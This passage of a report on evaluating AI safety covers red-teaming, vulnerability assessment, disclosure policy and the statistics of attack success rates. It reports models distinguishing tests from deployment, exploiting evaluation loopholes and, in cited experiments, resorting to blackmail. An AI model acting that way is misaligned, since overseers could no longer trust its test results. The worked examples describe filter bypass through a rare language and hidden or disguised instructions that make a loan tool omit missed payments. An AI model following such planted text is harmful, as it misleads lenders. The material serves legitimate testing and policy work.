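Red-teaming that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes red-teaming as empirically effective at finding vulnerabilities, but adds that red teams sometimes miss them and that the work is particularly difficult when several AI agents interact. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Their warning is about pre-deployment testing in general, but in red-teaming it casts more doubt on a failure to obtain a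 forbidden answer than on a success, because the model may have behaved better only because it was being tested, whereas a forbidden answer is a finding whether or not the model detected the test.

Readers need to know a lot about an exercise before they can interpret its results, and Feffer and colleagues found no standard for what to report. None of the six exercises came with a complete account of its cost, for example. They proposed a bank of questions for organisers to answer at each stage:

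- **Before:** Which version of the model will the team test, and with which safeguards? Is the aim to illustrate a few weaknesses, look for a broad range, or assess one in particular? How much risk is acceptable? What would count as success? Who is on the team, why, and what incentives do they have?
- **During:** Do the testers' time, computing power and other resources match those of the adversary? What instructions, access, methods and AI tools do they have?
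- **After:** Who can read the report, and why are any details missing? What did the exercise cost, and did it meet its own criteria? Who will make the repairs, how will anyone know whether they worked, and who is accountable?

Heidari's version for the Carnegie Mellon University workshop also includes the question of who can verify the report. The questions work well for exposing a vague exercise, but they do not set a pass mark. A developer could answer all of them honestly even if its red-teaming consisted of three employees testing the chatbot for one afternoon. A regulator who adopts the list must still decide which answers are good enough.

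### Inviting the public

Some organisers have tried to broaden their red teams by inviting the public. Kennedy and colleagues argue that the members of in-house teams are often too similar, and that these teams rely on the developer's categories of harm, which may not be the ones users would choose. Besides NIST's ARIA pilot, they describe two exercises from late 2024.

One exercise took place in October alongside CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security. The organisers drew the testers from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA exercise and divided them into two teams. Four model owners submitted office software for them to attack, with features such as making videos from text and answering questions about documents. The testers tried to make the software produce six categories of bad output from NIST's list of generative-AI risks, and they also assessed whether that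 list was a useful guide for red-teaming. The other exercise, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, looked for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries and languages, online and in person.

The Singapore exercise is the stronger case for public involvement, because a developer's own staff are unlikely to know which remarks would be insulting in nine places. Kennedy and colleagues add that the exercise produced data for building new benchmarks. Choosing the top scorers at CAMLIS made sense for finding faults, but it made the team less like the general public.

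Their paper mostly describes how the exercises worked and gives hardly any figures for what the testers found. Several of its authors also work for Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that helped to run all three. The paper shows that governments can organise exercises like these, but not that the public finds problems a good in-house team would miss. Public events are also unsuitable for the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, because a government would not want hundreds of volunteers competing to extract the most useful advice on them.

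### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues say that offering red-teaming as the answer to every concern about a model's safety comes close to security theatre, a measure that makes people feel safer without doing much to protect them. Some evidence supports this, since all six exercises turned up problematic behaviour and none led to a decision not to release the model. Companies often gave few details of their fixes, which made it difficult for outsiders to tell whether the fixes had dealt with the risks. Internal teams may be reluctant to recommend holding back their employer's product, and external teams often have no power to insist on it.

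Developers did not respond much better to outside researchers' reports, and mostly left the weaknesses in place. In one exception, researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data. OpenAI made the attack less likely to work, but only after the researchers published their paper, 90 days after first telling the company.

However, the same survey contains the best defence of red-teaming. The developers had already evaluated all of these models in other ways, including with automatic toxicity scores and sets of questions. In every case, red-teaming still revealed harmful behaviour that the more systematic methods seemed to have missed. This is to be expected, because a fixed test covers only the failures its designers thought of. The survey shows that red-teaming can add to other tests, but not how often it does, because six cases are a small sample and an exercise that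 found nothing might never have become a public report.

The release decisions are weaker evidence for the charge than they first appear, because a company may reasonably release a model after finding and repairing a fault. But the public could not see whether the repairs had worked. Red-teaming is worth requiring as a way to find failures, but it becomes theatre when a company can satisfy the requirement just by announcing that it held an exercise.

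### Red-teaming the two products

The invented developer's single model powers both a public chatbot and the bank's loan tool. For the chatbot, the threat model might be a person with an ordinary account, no training in biology and a few weeks to spare. Before the search, two biologists write down that an answer counts as a failure if it gives such a person practical help with a dangerous virus beyond what a standard textbook contains.

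The developer recruits people who are good at jailbreaks and speakers of several languages, and leaves the refusals and the output filter switched on. Direct questions fail. One tester spreads a request over twenty harmless-looking messages, and the chatbot refuses at the nineteenth. Another asks in a language with little text on the internet, and the chatbot answers. The filter lets the answer through because its makers trained it mainly on English. The biologists confirm that the answer meets their description, and a colleague reproduces it in four attempts out of ten.

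The team then repeats the search with the filter off to see what the model's refusals stop alone. Engineers retrain the filter on more languages, and new testers try languages not used in the retraining. They also ask ordinary questions about vaccines to check whether the retrained filter blocks those too. The team can then report that the failure occurred in this version and that the new testers failed to reproduce it after the repair. These tests don't measure how much information about viruses the model contains, because every tester worked through at least one safeguard.

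The bank's tool needs to be tested against a different adversary, probably by a different team. The most likely attacker is an applicant with a bad payment record who suspects that software will read the file first. A tester writes a letter of explanation and adds a line in white text on the white page, telling the tool to leave out missed payments. The summary omits them. The developer then strips hidden text from every document, so the tester puts the same instruction in visible text, worded as a note from the bank's compliance department, and it works again. These tests show that a dishonest applicant can hide a missed payment, but not how often the tool leaves one out of an honest file.

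## Vulnerability assessment

A vulnerability assessment covers the whole system and ranks the weaknesses it finds so that engineers know what to fix first. A red team can report a single weakness. The tester who hid an instruction in a loan application, for example, found one way to mislead the bank's tool, but she did not check whether former employees could still log in or who could copy the model's weights.

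### Listing weaknesses and exploiting them

In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit. NIST's glossary defines *vulnerability assessment* as a "systematic examination" of a system or product to identify security deficiencies and determine whether its security measures are adequate.

The assessor first agrees on a boundary with the system's owner, because a clean report covers only the machines inside that boundary. She then lists the computers, programs, user accounts, stored data and connections to other systems inside it. She checks each for weaknesses, such as a password that nobody has changed or a program with a known flaw. Many known flaws are numbered in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalogue that she can check the software against.

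Next she ranks the weaknesses she has found, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity out of 10. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes the three groups of measures in CVSS. The base measures cover features of the weakness that stay constant over time. Two optional groups adjust the score, one for things that change, such as whether a repair exists, and the other for the user's own setting, such as how much the user needs the data to stay secret. The owner then repairs the worst weaknesses, and the assessor checks the repairs.

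In a penetration test, testers try to break into a system. NIST's *penetration testing* entry collects seven definitions, most of which describe attempts to get around a system's security features. One of the seven describes penetration testing as a technique used within a vulnerability assessment. But *Vulnerability Assessment*, a glossary entry from the training firm Training Camp, says that assessors identify and rank weaknesses without exploiting them. A legal requirement should therefore state whether assessors may exploit the weaknesses they find, especially on a live system that holds customers' money.

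Suppose a bank's login page runs outdated software. An assessor records the flaw and its severity. A penetration tester uses the flaw to get in, which proves that it matters. A red team with the goal of reading a customer's file might ignore the login page and trick an employee into giving up a password. The bank would not learn from the red team's success that the login page needs an update.

### What carries over to AI systems

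Most of an AI system is ordinary software, and assessors can check its servers, login pages and access controls as they would at any other company. The weights are a file that a thief could copy. Any tools the model can call give attackers more ways in, because someone who misleads the model may be able to use whatever it can reach. According to CVE Board minutes, the programme's AI working group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves.

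NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, argues that CVE numbers should generally be for applications and frameworks, not for models. It regards bias and the memorising of training data as statistical behaviours that fall outside CVE's definition of a vulnerability. NVIDIA benefits from this reading because it sells AI products, but the reading is fair. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) quotes the definition, which requires "a negative impact on the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of a component. This means someone must be able to see secrets, tamper with something or stop it working.

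The failures of the model itself are harder to list. Cattell and Ghosh use the example of a spam filter, which everyone expects to miss some emails. A report of one missed email is therefore of little use, and even thousands might lead only to a small update of the training data. A report is valuable when it describes an easy, repeatable way past the filter. They also allow that some failures are unacceptable even once. A chatbot giving instructions for a dangerous virus would surely be one of these. The company has to decide which failures are unacceptable even once before anyone can say whether a single bad answer goes on the list.

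Repairing a model also differs from repairing conventional software. A programmer can often correct the faulty line of code and show that the attack no longer works. A model may have no such line, so its developer may have to retrain it, change its design or narrow its purpose.

Government testers found both software flaws and weaknesses in model safeguards at OpenAI, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The American testing centre CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for its users. In certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled a session remotely and impersonated the user. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse. The remedies included further training for classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous text. The ChatGPT Agent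 attack also depended partly on chance. It combined ordinary software flaws with hijacking of the agent and worked about half the time.

The catalogues have been slow to include such cases. Cattell and Ghosh counted two CVE entries for machine-learning systems. One concerned Proofpoint's email filter, which revealed scores so exact that outsiders could copy the model with relatively few queries. Proofpoint could fix this as it would any other software flaw, in this case by revealing less. CERT, a centre that coordinates the reporting of flaws, issued a public warning about a way to bypass Cylance's malware detector, but the bypass received no CVE number.

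Coverage has since improved. A companion catalogue of weakness types has an entry, reproduced in CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, on malicious instructions in the text that a language model reads. According to the entry, the model often cannot tell which instructions are malicious. But *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted only 40 public vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023, in AVID, a database made for AI flaws.

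A flaw in a hosted chatbot may never be listed in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. Users cannot see which version they are talking to, and nobody can reproduce the flaw after it is repaired. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes but generally not to flaws on its own servers, and its policy excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). A regulator should not take a short list of CVE entries as evidence that a chatbot is secure.

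The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) can understate the severity of an AI model's failures. A chatbot that explains how to make a virus more dangerous has leaked no private data, altered no file and stayed online, so an assessor who applied CVSS strictly could score the failure at zero. The base score is also designed for flaws that stay the same over time. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI risks, cites research on the limits of CVSS where a system's behaviour changes or varies from one run to the next. To rank a model's failures, an assessor needs a scale that counts harm to people outside the system, and she should report how often each failure occurred.

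### Weaknesses in the model and weaknesses it can find

Executive Order 14110's definition of red-teaming used "vulnerabilities" to mean weaknesses in an AI system, while its interim reporting duty used the word to mean flaws in other software that a model could find and exploit.

Princeton CITP (2024) told NIST that an AI system designed to find and exploit software flaws without human help poses very different risks from a model that can write about hacking, because the system could discover new ways to break in and carry out a multi-step attack. The same ability helps defenders but also adds to their work. Participants at a CVE Program forum (2026) on AI-enabled discovery described rising volumes of reports at every stage from checking to repair. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that some reports reaching software developers were completely inaccurate.

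The programme has responded with rules for AI companies that want to assign CVE numbers to flaws they discover. The CVE Program's six-month *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires a company to supply reproducible evidence, have a human validate each finding, and propose a repair where feasible. The rules do not require the company to look for flaws in its own model.

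Suppose a law tells the hypothetical developer to "assess its model for vulnerabilities". One team could check whether a thief could copy the weights. Another could give the model a large program and count the flaws it finds. Both could claim to have complied, but neither result would predict the other, because a model's skill at finding software flaws doesn't depend on how well its weights are guarded. That skill should be measured in a capability evaluation. The vulnerability assessor still needs the result, because poorly guarded weights are a more serious weakness if the stolen model would be good at breaking into computer systems.

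### Who gets legal protection

An assessor under contract has the owner's permission to test a system, but outsiders who find a flaw usually do not, and they depend on disclosure rules. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before publishing. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who test and report in good faith. Its coverage can depend on how "vulnerability" is defined.

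IBM's safe harbour (2025), for example, covers good-faith testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability". A researcher who gets the loan tool to reveal another customer's file has clearly found one, but someone who submits matched files to see whether foreign names get harsher summaries may not have, even if the bank would badly want to know the result. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, complained that AI companies discourage such work by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws.

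Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. More than a third had no public channel for reports, and only 48 mentioned AI flaws explicitly. Those 48 were much likelier than the others to offer a safe harbour (67% of their policies against 18%), but what they would accept varied with the type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
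|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model by querying it | 9 | 1 |
| Malicious instructions in the model's input | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent completely. It is reasonable not to pay a reward for these reasons, but they do little to justify leaving a tester without protection, because a jailbreak that helps a user build a biological weapon could harm other people.

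Excluding jailbreaks has practical consequences. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), Barton-Cooper describes emailing xAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and receiving only an automated reply. He and Gleave, who both work in AI safety research, add that safe harbours may not clearly apply to jailbreaks, since probing for harmful outputs breaks developers' usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks on weapons of this kind, but participants must sign agreements that bar them from sharing their findings with other developers or the public without consent. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks has no such agreement.

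On 20 January 2026 HackerOne (2026) launched a safe harbour for AI research, separate from its existing one for security research. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance lists unintended outputs and safety bypasses among the things researchers may test. It also recommends that a company not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and not withdraw protection afterwards.

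HackerOne, which sells testing programmes, offers this safe harbour to its customers. They can choose whether to adopt it, and it covers only AI systems that they own or control. If the invented developer adopted it and the bank did not, a tester of the loan tool could have the developer's permission and still face a claim from the bank. A private promise also cannot bind prosecutors, so it does not close the gap in the Justice Department's policy on good-faith research.

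In academic work on reporting, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader term "flaw", which it defines as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw can exist without an attacker and before anyone has been harmed. The paper compares 12 reporting systems, of which four accepted only vulnerabilities and only three allowed anonymous reports. Their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields.

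Their own free reporting tool accepts every kind of flaw and can send one report to several developers and coordinating bodies. Majumdar and colleagues had called for reports to be shared in a similar way, because a failure in one model may also occur in others. The tool's designers consulted 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and HackerOne, so it is independent of any one company but not of the industry. The designers have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

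A definition that includes breaches of "implicit" policies would be too vague for a requirement that a company find and list every flaw, because the company could never know when it had finished. It works much better for deciding which testers to protect, because a tester cannot know in advance whether a strange output will be a security matter. A law can use a narrow definition for what the company must assess and a broad one for what outsiders may safely report.

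### Assessing the two products

For the invented developer, the assessor draws the boundary around its servers, the stored weights, the public chatbot and the loan tool, including the tool's connection to the bank's files. The rest of the bank's network is outside. Her list might look like this:

| Severity | Weakness | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Thirty employees can copy the weights, and only four need to | Remove the others' access; set an alarm for large transfers |
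| High | The loan tool can open any customer's file | Let it open only the file it is summarising |
| High | The loan tool may follow instructions in an applicant's letter | No complete repair known; show loan officers missed payments taken directly from account records |
| Medium | The chatbot's filter may miss dangerous biology in untested languages | Add languages to its training; test again with each new version |
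| Medium | The chatbot's login page runs a program with a known flaw | Install the update |

She can confirm the login update in a few minutes, but she can only report how often a particular set of attempts still gets the loan tool to follow instructions in letters.

Some serious problems are missing from the list because they involve no attacker. If the tool leaves missed payments out of genuine files, the bank will lose money even though nobody has exploited the tool. The list also omits how much information about viruses the model contains, although the assessor had to assume that it contains a good deal when she rated the weights as critical.

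The bank would probably rank the open customer files first, since stolen weights would endanger the public more than the bank's customers. The assessor should therefore record whose losses she considered when she ranked the list.

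## Output-behaviour testing

The vulnerability assessor recorded that the chatbot's filter might miss dangerous biology in some languages, but not how often the chatbot gives a dangerous answer. Output-behaviour testing measures how often a system fails on a fixed set of inputs. The resulting rate applies only to similar inputs.

Many such tests are called benchmarks, although a benchmark can also measure ability. NIST's voluntary guidance on benchmarks, AI 800-2, covers choosing an objective and a benchmark, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST announced it as an initial public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. No final version appears to have followed, so a requirement that cites AI 800-2 should cite the January draft.

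The terms are inconsistent here too. Refusal testing is output-behaviour testing if the tester chooses the forbidden requests beforehand and counts how many the model refuses, because the tester doesn't adapt the requests to the model's answers. But NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, treats refusal testing as a form of "red-team testing" and leaves it out of its guidance on good practice.

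### From a rule to a rate

The bank's loan tool is easy to test this way because its failures are common enough to count. The bank wants to know how often a summary leaves out a missed payment.

The tester first writes the rule that a summary fails if the account history shows a payment more than 30 days late and the summary doesn't mention it. Two people could apply that rule to the same file and nearly always agree. But a rule can be precise and still useless. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that counts an answer as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus".

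A more common mistake is to count every refusal as a pass and every answer as a failure. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, shows why this can go wrong. Scale AI built it with NIST's testing centre CAISI (now CAISSI), and the questions are about work that could lead to a useful material or a harmful one. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested roughly 30 models, and that they usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use. Some of those answers may have been right to give, so the rule has to describe the dangerous content and not just the act of answering. Scale also reported that the models were about 50% accurate, so the same questions tested ability as well as behaviour.

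Next the tester chooses the inputs. For the bank, she draws 2,000 files at random from last year's loan applications. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the document AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because another sample of questions would have given a slightly different result. NIST compared 22 models and found that two models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The bank cares about next year's files, so it needs the generalized figure, with its wider margin of error.

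Badly chosen inputs can make a product look more dangerous than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, which some models had answered up to 52% of the time without any attempt to trick them. The rates were high partly because of the requests themselves. One asked how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if a model had complied.

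The tester then fixes and records the configuration, which includes the model's version, standing instructions, filters and temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. She uses the bank's own settings, because a rate measured under any others would apply to a different product.

Because of that element of chance, the same file can produce a good summary one day and a bad one the next, so she runs each file several times. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, not an optional setting. It draws on a study of 14 models in which researchers ran each task five times and often got different outcomes under identical conditions. Two tools might each fail on one summary in ten. The bank can send scanned documents to a person if one tool always fails on them, but it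 has no such remedy if the other tool fails at random.

Somebody has to judge the summaries, and with thousands of them it will often be another language model. Judges make two kinds of error. They miss some real failures, and they flag some outputs that were fine. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the rate that a tester should expect to measure:

measured rate = (share of real failures caught × true rate) + (share of good outputs wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

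When failures are rare, the second term can be much larger than the first. Suppose the tool's true failure rate is 0.1%, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good summaries. The measured rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and about 92% of the flagged summaries will be false alarms.

A judge can also make two equally safe products look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge catches 90% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its good outputs, but catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for the second. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this difference, so the tester should have people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each system, and should report missed failures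 and wrong flags separately.

The scoring software can also go wrong. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe faults in their own tests of two small models on five safety benchmarks. On one benchmark, the program that extracted answers from a model's text could read only 44% of them and counted the rest as wrong. The researchers also tried to change how the answer choices were labelled, but the change never reached the program that scored the model, so on two benchmarks every "changed" question was identical to the original. Nobody could have spotted either fault from the final numbers. The study is too small to show how common such faults are, but they are a good reason to keep the raw outputs and let someone else check them.

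Finally, the tester reports the failure rate and its uncertainty. If the summaries of 12 of the 2,000 files omitted the missed payment on the first run, the failure rate is 0.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 1.0%. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. Princeton's researchers would also report the severity of the failures, because omitting 12 late payments of £20 matters less to the bank than omitting one default.

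The report also has to state what was counted, such as prompts or answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's published account of its Claude 2 model. Anthropic gave the model 328 prompts and collected five answers to each. For four of the prompts (1.2%), at least one answer was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The share of harmful answers would better reflect what customers receive, but Anthropic didn't publish how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

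The same method can test whether the loan tool writes harsher summaries about applicants with foreign names. The tester takes 1,000 files and makes two versions of each, identical except that one has a foreign name. A judge who can't see the names picks the harsher summary in each pair, if there is one. Suppose the judge picks the foreign name's summary in 140 pairs, the other in 90, and neither in the remaining 770. If the name made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in a thousand tests.

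### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that, according to a judge, produced the forbidden output. Companies and researchers use it to claim that one model is safer than another, that a fix worked, or that a new jailbreak is better than an old one.

Chouldechova and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, argue that many of these comparisons are unsound. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate, in the way that a poll of 1,000 people is an estimate of what a country thinks. Three things define the quantity that it estimates:

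- **The success criteria** state exactly which outputs count as a success for the attacker.
- **The distribution of prompts** is the population of harmful requests from which the tester draws her sample.
- **The test conditions** include the attacker's knowledge, resources and number of tries.

Changing any of the three changes the quantity, even if the model stays the same. Comparing two rates is meaningful if two conditions hold. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues liken a failure of this condition to a medical trial that compares patients' two-year survival on a new drug with their three-year survival on the old one. The second, measurement validity, is that each test measures the quantity it is supposed to. A test fails this condition if requests it labels harmful are actually harmless, or if its judges are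 uneven.

The easiest mistake in comparing results is to overlook the number of attempts. Much of this research reports the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded, rather than the share of attacks that succeeded. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The same model under the same attack could therefore have a reported rate of 1% or 98%, depending on the number of attempts.

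One research team reported that its jailbreak succeeded 89% of the time against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an established method. But the team counted the best of 392 answers to each request for its own method, and only a single answer for the established one. The new method worked by varying settings such as temperature. Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the experiment and found that most settings barely changed the success rate of a single attempt, which stayed near 20%, but that the success rate for the best of 49 attempts rose with the temperature.

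Two temperature settings can give the same success rate on a single attempt but very different rates over repeated attempts. Suppose a tester has 100 harmful requests. At a low temperature, 20 of them always succeed and 80 never do, so the success rate is 20% whether the tester tries each request once or 49 times. At a high temperature, each request has a one-in-five chance of succeeding on any attempt. The single-attempt rate is still 20%, but with 49 attempts nearly every request succeeds at least once.

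Repeating a plain request can also work about as well as using a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, without a jailbreak, and got at least one forbidden answer for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and current models may give very different rates, but repeated attempts give any model whose answers vary more chances to produce a forbidden one.

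Both ways of counting are valid, but they apply to different users. The single-attempt rate applies to a customer who asks the chatbot a question once. Someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous can regenerate the answer many times, unless the developer notices and closes the account. The tester should base the number of tries on the threat model and report it, because an attack success rate is close to meaningless without it.

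The criticism applies when someone compares one company's success rate (the number of successes divided by the number of attempts) with another's. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that it does not apply to a red team that only wants to prove that a failure can occur.

### How much a clean result proves

Companies particularly like to report that a test found nothing. Suppose a developer asks its chatbot 3,000 dangerous biology questions with all its safeguards on, and the judge finds no dangerous answers. This result does not show that the failure rate is zero.

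If the true failure rate is p and the questions are independent, the chance of 3,000 answers without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% when p is 0.1%, and smaller when p is higher, so statisticians call about 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. When a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of trials approximates this bound.

A popular chatbot handles so many requests that even a 0.1% rate could mean many dangerous answers. The clean test is compatible with anything from zero to about 1,000 dangerous answers per million similar requests. To lower the upper bound to one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean answers.

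If the judge catches only half of the dangerous answers, the bound on the true rate doubles to about 0.2%.

Kaur, who works at the research arm of a security company, asks a related question: how much should a clean result change someone's mind? Her preprint compares two hypotheses. Under one, the model's harm rate is p, and under the other, it is half of that. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean run at the higher rate divided by its chance at the lower rate:

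likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Here n is the number of prompts. To update a belief, we multiply the odds of the higher rate by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the test provides no evidence for either rate, and smaller ratios are stronger evidence for the lower rate.

If the harm rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio after 138 clean prompts is (0.99/0.995)¹³⁸, or 0.499, so the clean run halves the odds of the higher rate. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a probability of about 33%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, even 520 clean prompts give a ratio of only 0.77, and the same person would move from 50% to about 44%. The longer test is weaker evidence because a clean run was likely at either rate. A model that failed 0.1% of the time would still get through 520 prompts without a failure 59% of the time.

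Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean prompts needed to bring the ratio down to a chosen threshold, τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)], which is roughly −2 ln τ / p

Kaur's results for three harm rates are:

| Harm rate under the worse hypothesis | Clean prompts to halve the odds | To cut the odds tenfold | To cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
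| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

A regulator can choose the column by deciding how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If she thinks it would be a hundred times worse, and she starts with even odds that the model is unsafe, she needs the hundredfold cut in those odds. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions, which is plenty for a harm that occurs once in a hundred answers but far too few for one that occurs once in ten thousand.

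The formula is old and simple, as Kaur acknowledges, and its usefulness depends on which two hypotheses it compares. A model that gives dangerous biology answers 0.5% of the time is not safe just because it is better than one that does so 1% of the time. A regulator could compare p with zero instead, but a small test would still provide little evidence. For 520 prompts with no failures and p = 0.1%, the ratio would fall only from 0.77 to 0.59.

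Kaur also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure, carrying 1.4 times as much evidence at a harm rate of 1% with 520 prompts. The claim is correct but easy to misread, because a single failure is also evidence for the lower rate when a model with a 1% harm rate should fail about five times. A single failure is still unacceptable if it is a usable recipe for a dangerous virus.

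### Searches that need fewer trials

The table applies to testers who ask a fixed list of questions and wait for a failure. A skilled red team that searches for failures can learn much more from each trial, so the table does not show that testing for rare harms is hopeless.

In Kaur's framework, the value of a search depends on how differently it turns out on unsafe and safe models. Suppose a week-long red-teaming campaign would get a dangerous answer out of 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign gets no dangerous answer, the likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or 0.11, which lowers a 50% probability that the model is unsafe to 10%. A fixed list would need roughly 4,400 prompts, all without a harmful answer, to do the same if it were separating a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

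A high attack success rate against unsafe models doesn't by itself show how much a clean result is worth. Suppose a different campaign also succeeds against 90% of unsafe models, but against 85% of acceptable ones too, perhaps because its judge flags harmless textbook material. It would fail against 10% of unsafe models and 15% of acceptable ones, a ratio of 0.67, so its failure would be only weak evidence that a model is acceptable. If the two success rates were equal, its failure would provide no evidence either way.

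These percentages are illustrative, and the comparison with the fixed list somewhat favours the red team, because two models that respond so differently to an attack are easier to tell apart than two whose failure rates differ by half. To get real figures, the developer would need to run the campaign on a model that it knows to be unsafe, such as a copy of its own model with the refusals trained away, and on one that it has good reason to think acceptable, which is harder to find. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build unsafe models of this kind but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

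The developer must also count a hundred messages from one tester as a single trial if the tester based each message on the previous reply. For a second trial, a different tester who has not seen the results must start again.

### When prompts are not independent

Fixed lists have a similar weakness. All the calculations above assume that each prompt is an independent chance for the model to fail, but test writers often build their lists by rewording a few hundred questions. If the model refuses one of ten versions of a question about growing a virus, it will probably refuse the other nine.

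In the worst case, all ten versions of a question succeed or fail together, so the developer's 3,000 prompts count as only 300 and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 1%. Most cases are less extreme, and statisticians adjust for them by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each question and ρ measures how alike the model's responses to them are, from 0 to 1. With ten versions and a ρ of 0.1, the 3,000 prompts count as about 1,580, and the bound is a little under 0.2%. Kaur warns that this correction is approximate and recommends a statistical model that includes the grouping directly. Either way, the developer has to disclose how it wrote its prompts, because a reader who knows only that there were 3,000 can't calculate the bound.

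### Behaviour in tests and behaviour in use

Even a correctly calculated bound applies only to requests like those in the test. If the developer wrote all 3,000 questions in English, the bound does not cover requests in the rare language that a red-teamer used to get her answer.

Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real messages from chatbot users. By her measures, the harmful prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real messages. Most users are not attackers, so a set of attacks should look different from everyday conversation, and the result is a weaker criticism of the prompt sets than it seems. Kaur points out that testers lack a large public collection of real attacks to compare the prompts with.

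A harder problem is that models may behave better in tests than in real use. Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly distinguish between the two. Test questions often have a recognisable style. They can be unusually blunt, or describe an improbable situation that gives the model an easy opportunity to misbehave. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites work by Lynch and colleagues, who tested models from several developers in scenarios where the models' goals conflicted with those of the company using them. Some models resorted to blackmail, and models also distinguished test settings from deployment.

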